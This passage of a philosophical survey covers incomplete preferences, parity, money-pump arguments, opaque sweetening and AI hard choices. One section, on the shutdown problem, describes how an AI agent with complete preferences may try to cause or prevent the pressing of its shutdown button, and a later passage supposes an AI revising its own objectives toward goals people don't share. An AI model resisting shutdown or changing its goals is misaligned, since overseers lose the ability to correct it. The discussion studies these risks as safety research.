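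To show that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, Thornley assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can reason by backward induction, predicting its later choices and using those predictions to make earlier ones. Suppose that giving up hot tea led only to a choice between warm tea and lukewarm tea. The policy would rule out both. But an agent that foresaw this would have kept the hot tea, since it prefers hot tea to either. An agent that did not foresee it might lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance or poor reasoning, not its preferences.

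### Gustafsson's four offers

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump is a poor scheme for exploiting anyone, because the agent may just keep the coffee. But he thinks it is irrational to accept both trades, and he argues that the second trade can't be the mistake. By then the hot tea is no longer available, and only the remaining options should matter. This principle, *decision-tree separability*, conflicts with Thornley's policy, which makes the choice between coffee and warm tea depend on what the agent turned down. Gustafsson concludes that the mistake is to accept the coffee. Whether this is a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later, so the agent should refuse the coffee even if it would have stopped there.

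He then designs a pump that forces a loss on an agent with this kind of caution. In a version of his example with drinks, the options also include lukewarm tea at (6, 3) and stale coffee at (3, 7). The agent starts with hot tea and receives up to four offers. Accepting an offer ends the series, and refusing leads to the next one.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing may lead to | The cautious agent |
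|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | warm tea | lukewarm tea or fresh coffee | accepts |
| 2 | lukewarm tea | fresh coffee | may do either |
| 3 | fresh coffee | hot tea or stale coffee | accepts |
| 4 | stale coffee | keeping the hot tea | may do either |

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it has no preference and might choose either drink. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with stale coffee, which is worse than fresh coffee, and could not lead to anything it prefers to fresh coffee, so it would accept. The second offer is then effectively a choice between lukewarm tea and fresh coffee, and the agent might again take either. Refusing the first offer might therefore lead to lukewarm tea, which is worse than warm tea, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to warm tea. So it accepts the warm tea, although it could have kept the hot tea by refusing all four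 offers.

The agent loses here only because it takes precautions against its own later choices. If it could rely on itself to refuse every offer, it would keep the hot tea without acting against any preference. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule, and accepts that his argument would fail if such a rule could make the other choice irrational. Separability rules this out, and *Money-Pump Arguments* has a separate section against resolute choice. But the comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks. The usual sunk-cost mistake is to choose a worse option because of past spending, whereas Thornley's agent takes the past into account only when it has no preference between its options.

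Gustafsson also asks whether incomplete preferences are irrational, while the argument about AI is a prediction about what advanced agents will be like. An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids the loss whether or not its preferences are rational. If the defence of completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity are undermined too, since they rely on completeness.

### Would such agents complete their own preferences?

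In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that gaps are unstable even if nobody exploits them. John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those, as with the two teas and the coffee. Suppose they are offered pizzas at random and accept one only if both prefer it to what they have. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, so they miss any later chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni, though David would have vetoed that swap anyway.

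They can do better with a contract. John agrees to allow a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which closes the gap in their preferences. If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this contract might be a bad deal for one of them. They can then randomise, so that each gives up his veto only with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, both expect to gain, because they get anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell infer that an agent with such gaps has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that it will keep doing so until a utility function can represent them.

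They acknowledge that John and David, oddly, ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. An agent's designer or training process might do the planning instead. The contract may also fail if the two men expect different offers. Thornley presses the first point, arguing that if the pair knew that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept the anchovy without a contract. He generalises his policy into the Caprice Rule, which excludes any series of trades if another available series has a result at least as good on every scale and better on one. Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain series as a gamble, which helps only if the agent can compare gambles.

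*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formalises this side of the debate with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and follows any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Instead of transitivity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This is a strong answer to the claim that gaps in preference must lead to dominated strategies. But like Thornley's policy, the rule lets past options influence present choices, so it won't persuade someone who accepts separability.

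Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete, a worry he calls "trammelling". The drinker who has given up hot tea will reliably choose coffee over warm tea, and an observer might think she prefers coffee. Petersen's example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but at the start it could have gone either way. He thinks the same is true of an agent that knows the structure of its choices, or at least has beliefs about it. For some cases in which the agent is unaware of what lies ahead, he proves that trammelling doesn't occur if no new options appear, and that some gaps in its preferences always remain if they do.

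### Gaps as a design aim for AI

Some AI safety researchers hope that Petersen is right, because they want to build agents with incomplete preferences. They are working on the *shutdown problem*, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent anyone pressing it, and is otherwise competent. Thornley has proved theorems that suggest this is hard for agents with complete preferences. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often prefer that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed, and will then try to make that happen.

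Suppose an agent could shut down today or keep working until tomorrow. If its preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between the two only if it is exactly indifferent. A slightly better result tomorrow would then make it prefer to keep running, and a slightly worse one would make it prefer to shut down. If it has a gap instead, making tomorrow's result slightly better or worse leaves it without a preference, just as an extra $1,000 didn't make the legal career better than the philosophical one. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have gaps between shorter and longer runs while keeping ordinary preferences among runs of the same length. The proposal doesn't depend on parity, because the agent only has to lack a preference between the two runs, whether or not it judges them comparable.

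Keeping the gap may be harder. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist coming to prefer Y, because it would then choose the option it now ranks lower. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason, since neither choice is worse by its present preferences. Thornley acknowledges this is a serious limitation. Petersen's results don't remove it, because they concern how an agent with given preferences chooses, not whether it would change those preferences.

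*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers incomplete preferences in the people who train AI. Developers commonly ask a person which of two answers from a language model is better, without letting her say that she can't compare them. If she has to choose, she may pick at random and give the opposite verdict another time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look less than fully rational to the AI, which may give it less reason to defer to her. For shutdown, they instead give the instruction to shut down infinitely more weight than any other task. This drops the axiom of continuity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and doesn't require gaps in preference between longer and shorter runs.

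The theorems may also fail to describe the dangerous case. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes an agent's unconditional preferences about the button from its preferences once someone has asked it to shut down. An agent that cares about human wishes would not be indifferent between obeying the request and evading it, even if everything else were the same. If so, complete preferences need not make an agent hard to shut down. But this works only if the agent cares about the request. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if it doesn't, since an agent with the right gap would lack the preference for a longer run that could lead it to resist.

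## Choosing one option when neither is better

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every losing trade and still be free to take either the tea or the coffee. Someone who finds a legal and a philosophical career on a par is in a similar position. She knows not to swap either career for a worse version of itself, but knowing this isn't enough for her to choose between them.

### Raz on the will

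Joseph Raz explains this kind of choice without using parity. On his view, we use reason to find out which options are eligible, meaning that no other option is better. If two eligible options are incomparable, our reasons favour neither, and we pick one by an act of will. Raz distinguishes this from a tie between equally good options, where it doesn't matter which we take. Two incomparable careers may lead to very different lives, so the choice matters even though reason can't guide it.

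Raz gives the example of choosing between a pear and a banana for dessert. He holds that wanting the pear is not a reason to have it, but can make taking it rational. Chang objects in *Hard Choices* that if wanting the pear was relevant to the original comparison, Raz counts it twice. If it wasn't, she argues, he has changed the question, and the pear may be better by the new standard.

Raz could reply that a rational choice needs only some reason in its favour and no overall reason against it. The pear tastes good, nothing outweighs this, and wanting it only settles which of two permissible fruits you eat. Chang recognises this reading but rejects it, because she thinks "not worse" can mean two things. It describes how comparable options compare, but it is true of incomparable options only because they don't compare at all, and she thinks that can't justify a choice. But the pear still tastes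 good, and it is odd to say that someone who eats it for that reason is not acting rationally.

Chang wants each relation between options to have its own rational response. If one option is better, you choose it. If they are equally good, you pick either, perhaps by flipping a coin. If they are incomparable, you can only "plump" for one, which she regards as an arbitrary selection outside rational agency. If they are on a par, you can do what she calls "committing" to one.

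### Committing and drifting

Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. *Given reasons* come from facts outside the agent's will, such as what a career pays or how interesting it is. *Will-based reasons* come from the agent, who creates them by putting her will behind some feature of an option. Suppose an agent's given reasons for careers in law and philosophy are on a par. If she commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, that excitement becomes a will-based reason as well as a given one, and she may have most reason, all things considered, to be a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons might commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to be a lawyer.

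A commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, unlike a promise. It also doesn't bind the agent later, unlike the resolute choice that some decision theorists recommend against money pumps. You can commit to building a life with George and withdraw the next moment if you can no longer put yourself behind his needs. If you had also married him, you might still owe him alimony, but that obligation would come from the marriage rather than the commitment.

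Chang's argument that commitments create reasons has three steps. First, committing can't be reduced to believing, wanting, intending or planning, and essentially involves willing something to be a reason. Second, anyone who does this presupposes that it can succeed, much as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that stipulating can give it one. Third, Chang finds it implausible that willing merely triggers a reason that was already there, as a promise does. The argument depends most on the third step, and a sceptic can accept the second without going further, since people can presuppose that an activity works when it doesn't.

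The will's power to create reasons has limits. Chang thinks that Kantians, who ground all practical reasons in the will, struggle to explain why nobody can will a reason to maim or murder. On her account, given reasons constrain what the will can do, and will-based reasons may decide the choice when the given reasons are on a par. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang calls this an "activist" view of rationality. She opposes the "passivist" view, on which a rational agent only discovers reasons and responds to them.

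The agent could also pick one of the two careers by tossing a coin, but the toss would give her no more reason to be in that career than she had before. Chang concludes that tossing a coin between careers on a par would be irrational, at least if the only basis for tossing it is how the careers compare.

This is hard to reconcile with her remarks on *drifting*. An agent drifts if she takes the legal career because it is the easiest path or would please her parents, without committing herself to either consideration. Chang accepts that drifting is rational, because the drifter doesn't act against her given reasons. But someone who tosses a coin doesn't act against them either, and has no fewer will-based reasons than the drifter. Chang could say that someone who tosses a coin mistakenly treats the careers as interchangeable. But that objection wouldn't apply to someone who knows they are on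 a par and tosses a coin only because she has to start somewhere.

### Boot's objection

Boot argues that none of this gives parity a practical role that incomparability lacks. He distinguishes three ways reason can justify a choice. A choice is *permissible* if the option is not worse than its rival, *indifferent* if the two are equally good, and *required* if the option is better. Under both Chang's parity and Raz's incomparability, either choice is permissible and neither is required, and it still matters which option the agent takes. Describing the two careers as on a par therefore doesn't help the agent, just as a new explanation of an untreatable disease doesn't help the patient.

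In 2005 Chang proposed that parity differs from equality in practice because your earlier choices can limit what you may choose when options are on a par, but not when they are equally good. Boot correctly replies that, because of the merit pump, earlier choices can also limit what you may choose when options are incomparable.

He also discusses will-based reasons, working from a summary that Chang sent him before she published the view. He finds nothing in it that Raz doesn't already say, but he overlooks a difference. For Raz, the will selects an option without changing the balance of reasons, whereas Chang's agent changes that balance. Chang can therefore explain how a person who began with no stronger reason for either career can later have most reason to be a philosopher. Raz can say only that philosophy was permissible and that the person chose it.

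However, commitment doesn't remove the indeterminacy that Boot complains about. Before the agent commits, she has no more reason to commit to excitement than to security, so the arbitrariness moves from the choice of career to the choice of commitment. Chang would not call the choice of commitment arbitrary, because she thinks we make ourselves into particular people by committing. But Raz can say that we also do this by choosing between incomparable options. It is also unclear why people, if they can create reasons at all, could do so only when options are on a par. Chang answers that incomparable options fall outside rational choice, but Raz denies this. So the idea of commitment adds to Raz's account of the will, but someone who rejects parity could adopt it.

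Boot also worries about public decisions. A person who picks a career may be shaping her own identity, but a government choosing between economic growth and the environment usually has no single will that can commit to either.

### A coin with sweetened prizes

So far the agent has known what each option would bring. Caspar Hare showed in 2010 that uncertainty creates a further problem. Suppose you have a preferential gap between A and B, and that it survives a small improvement to either, as in the small-improvement test. A+ and B+ are the improved versions. You have to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

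| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

This is called *opaque sweetening*. You will have no preference between A and B+ if the coin lands heads, or between B and A+ if it lands tails. Yet the sweetened gamble offers an improved version of each prize at the same odds.

The main argument for requiring the sweetened gamble appeals to *stochastic dominance*. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) introduce the idea with money in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first is plainly the one to take, even though it pays less on tails, because it offers the same chances of larger sums. In general, one gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible prize, it is at least as likely as the other to give you something you want at least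 as much as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to. The sweetened gamble dominates the plain one in this sense. Both gambles have a one-half chance of giving you something at least as good as A, and the same is true for B. But the sweetened gamble also has a one-half chance of giving you something at least as good as A+, while the plain gamble has none.

Hare also gives a more direct argument. Suppose we swap the prizes in the sweetened gamble, so that it gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. It is now better than the plain gamble however the coin lands. Since the coin is fair, you shouldn't care which face goes with which prize, so you should also prefer the original sweetened gamble to the plain one.

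The argument for permitting either gamble is that you would have no preference between them if you knew how the coin had landed, whether heads or tails. You know this in advance, so it seems you may have no preference now. Miriam Schoenfield and, separately, Bales, Cohen and Handfield have defended principles of this kind. Schoenfield adds that decision theory is supposed to help us get better outcomes, and neither gamble can lead to a better outcome than the other would have.

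Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always adopt the attitudes of our better-informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you A on heads and A+ on tails. You know that you will prefer one to the other after the toss, but you should be indifferent before it. Defenders of the argument must explain why you may adopt your informed self's lack of preference but not their lack of indifference.

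They also think what you care about in the outcomes favours the sweetened gamble. Suppose A is life as a lawyer, which pays better, B is life as a poet, which is more fulfilling, and the improvement is an extra dollar. The plain gamble gives you the less fulfilling life on heads and the more fulfilling one on tails. The sweetened gamble reverses this, so fulfilment favours neither. The salary difference cancels out in the same way, except that the sweetened gamble always includes the extra dollar. You can reach this conclusion without deciding how much fulfilment is worth in dollars.

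Francis and Gustafsson defend the claim that you should be indifferent to which face of the coin goes with A and which with B. In their example, you prefer both an apple and an orange to poison in every respect. Neither fruit is incomparable with the poison, so you shouldn't mind which of two equally likely results brings the fruit and which the poison. Now suppose a lottery has three equally likely numbers that give, in order, apple, orange and poison. If you swap the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, then the apple with the poison again, the numbers give orange, apple and poison. You should be indifferent to each swap because it exchanges a fruit with the poison. Together, the swaps exchange the apple and the orange, so you should be indifferent to that exchange too.

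This argument assumes that indifference is transitive and that you can ignore an outcome that two gambles share. Someone who permits the plain gamble must give up one of these assumptions or deny that you should be indifferent to the swaps even when one prize is poison. The case for taking the sweetened gamble is stronger, and taking it doesn't require a preference between the lawyer's life and the poet's.

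### Mira's marbles

Lederman describes a harder case in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira has five marbles and five matchsticks, and values each additional one as much as the last. She has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of either while losing two of the other. She can play a game in which she flips a coin. On heads she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept for nothing. But she doesn't prefer either result of the game to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should want to play. Swapping which result goes with heads and which with tails, as in Hare's argument, doesn't help, because she still wouldn't prefer either one to what she has.

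Lederman shows that two plausible principles nevertheless require her to play. The first is that she should value a gamble at its average if it affects only marbles or only matchsticks. The second is that replacing part of a gamble with something she likes just as much shouldn't change how much she likes the whole. Together they imply that a four-sided die is worth nothing to her if its faces win four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, win four marbles and lose four marbles. She should therefore want to roll the die if four marbles are added to the face that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the face that loses marbles. Two faces of this improved die win four marbles, and one of them also loses four matchsticks, so on average these two faces win four marbles and lose two matchsticks. The same is true of the other two faces with marbles and matchsticks swapped, so the improved die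 is worth the same to her as the game.

Lederman thinks a preference for the game would be baseless, but he has doubts about each way of resolving the problem, including calling incomplete preferences irrational. Francis and Gustafsson would allow Mira to play. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so you might well prefer the sure offer, even if you don't prefer it to either of the other packages alone. This makes Mira's preference less strange, although someone who shares Lederman's doubts may point out that nobody receives the average package.

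### Hard choices for machines

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines that make decisions for people should face hard choices as we do if they are to share our values. She says that, as far as the relation between its options is concerned, a machine may always toss a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when its options are on a par. The claim about uncertainty is too broad, since the gambles for money are uncertain and only one is rational to choose. She also cites the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who argued in 2021 that hard choices set a "hard limit" on building AI that makes decisions. In Cherwell's 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts our values, and that doing so at scale produces misalignment.

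*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) quotes Chang's conclusion that a machine facing a hard choice should halt and await human input, and argues that current AI agents can't do this. Wang counts a choice as hard whenever neither option is better and they are not equal, so the term covers incomparability as well as parity. The *Identification Problem* is that systems built as optimisers cannot recognise such choices. Some add up weighted scores for each objective, so every pair of options comes out ranked or tied. Others list every option that can't be improved in one respect without loss in another. But such a list can include a pair that is easy to rank, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and it doesn't separate ties from hard choices.

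A language model can label a choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that it is only playing the part of a decision-maker, and that its training data rarely separate hard choices from ties or ignorance. The second point is better, because someone who has handed a decision to a language model needs it to flag the hard cases whether or not it is really choosing. One could also run the small-improvement test on the model's answers, though the result would be open to the same doubts as with people.

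Wang thinks the failure matters because there is often no single correct way to weigh, say, efficiency against fairness, and a system that uses a single weighting anyway departs from the values it is supposed to follow. Choices are also poor evidence of values. If someone goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona, she may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking further.

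Human input is not always a solution. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and sometimes dangerous, and Wang expects similar trouble in financial trading and the military. But people can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. In one of Wang's examples, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, which traded off fewer total deaths against more equal access across regions. They ruled out the rules that were worse all round and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Once the policymakers have chosen, a computer can rank patients without further human input. This saves part of Chang's proposal, although the policymakers still face Boot's problem of making a collective choice that their reasons don't settle.

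Wang's tentative remedy is to give one agent several reward models, which score options using slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury. It works like the scoring model for Mozart and Michelangelo, so it would pass the small-improvement test. Wang hasn't tested whether it is feasible, and someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable. The design also commits the agent to one side of the disputes about gambling. If each model scores a gamble by its average, they will all rank Hare's sweetened gamble higher, and they will all rank playing above not playing in Mira's case.

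Even an agent that recognised hard choices would face the *Resolution Problem*. To resolve a hard choice, in Wang's sense, an agent must deliberate until it prefers one option, which people do partly by revising what they want. Some AI systems can modify their own objectives to a limited extent, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Picking at random would be easy and fast, and Wang, unlike Chang, sees nothing wrong with doing so for a choice like Lisbon or Barcelona. For more serious choices, an AI that could revise its objectives might be easier to hold accountable than one that tossed a coin, if it makes sense to hold an AI accountable at all. But such an AI might also pursue goals that people don't share, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build one.
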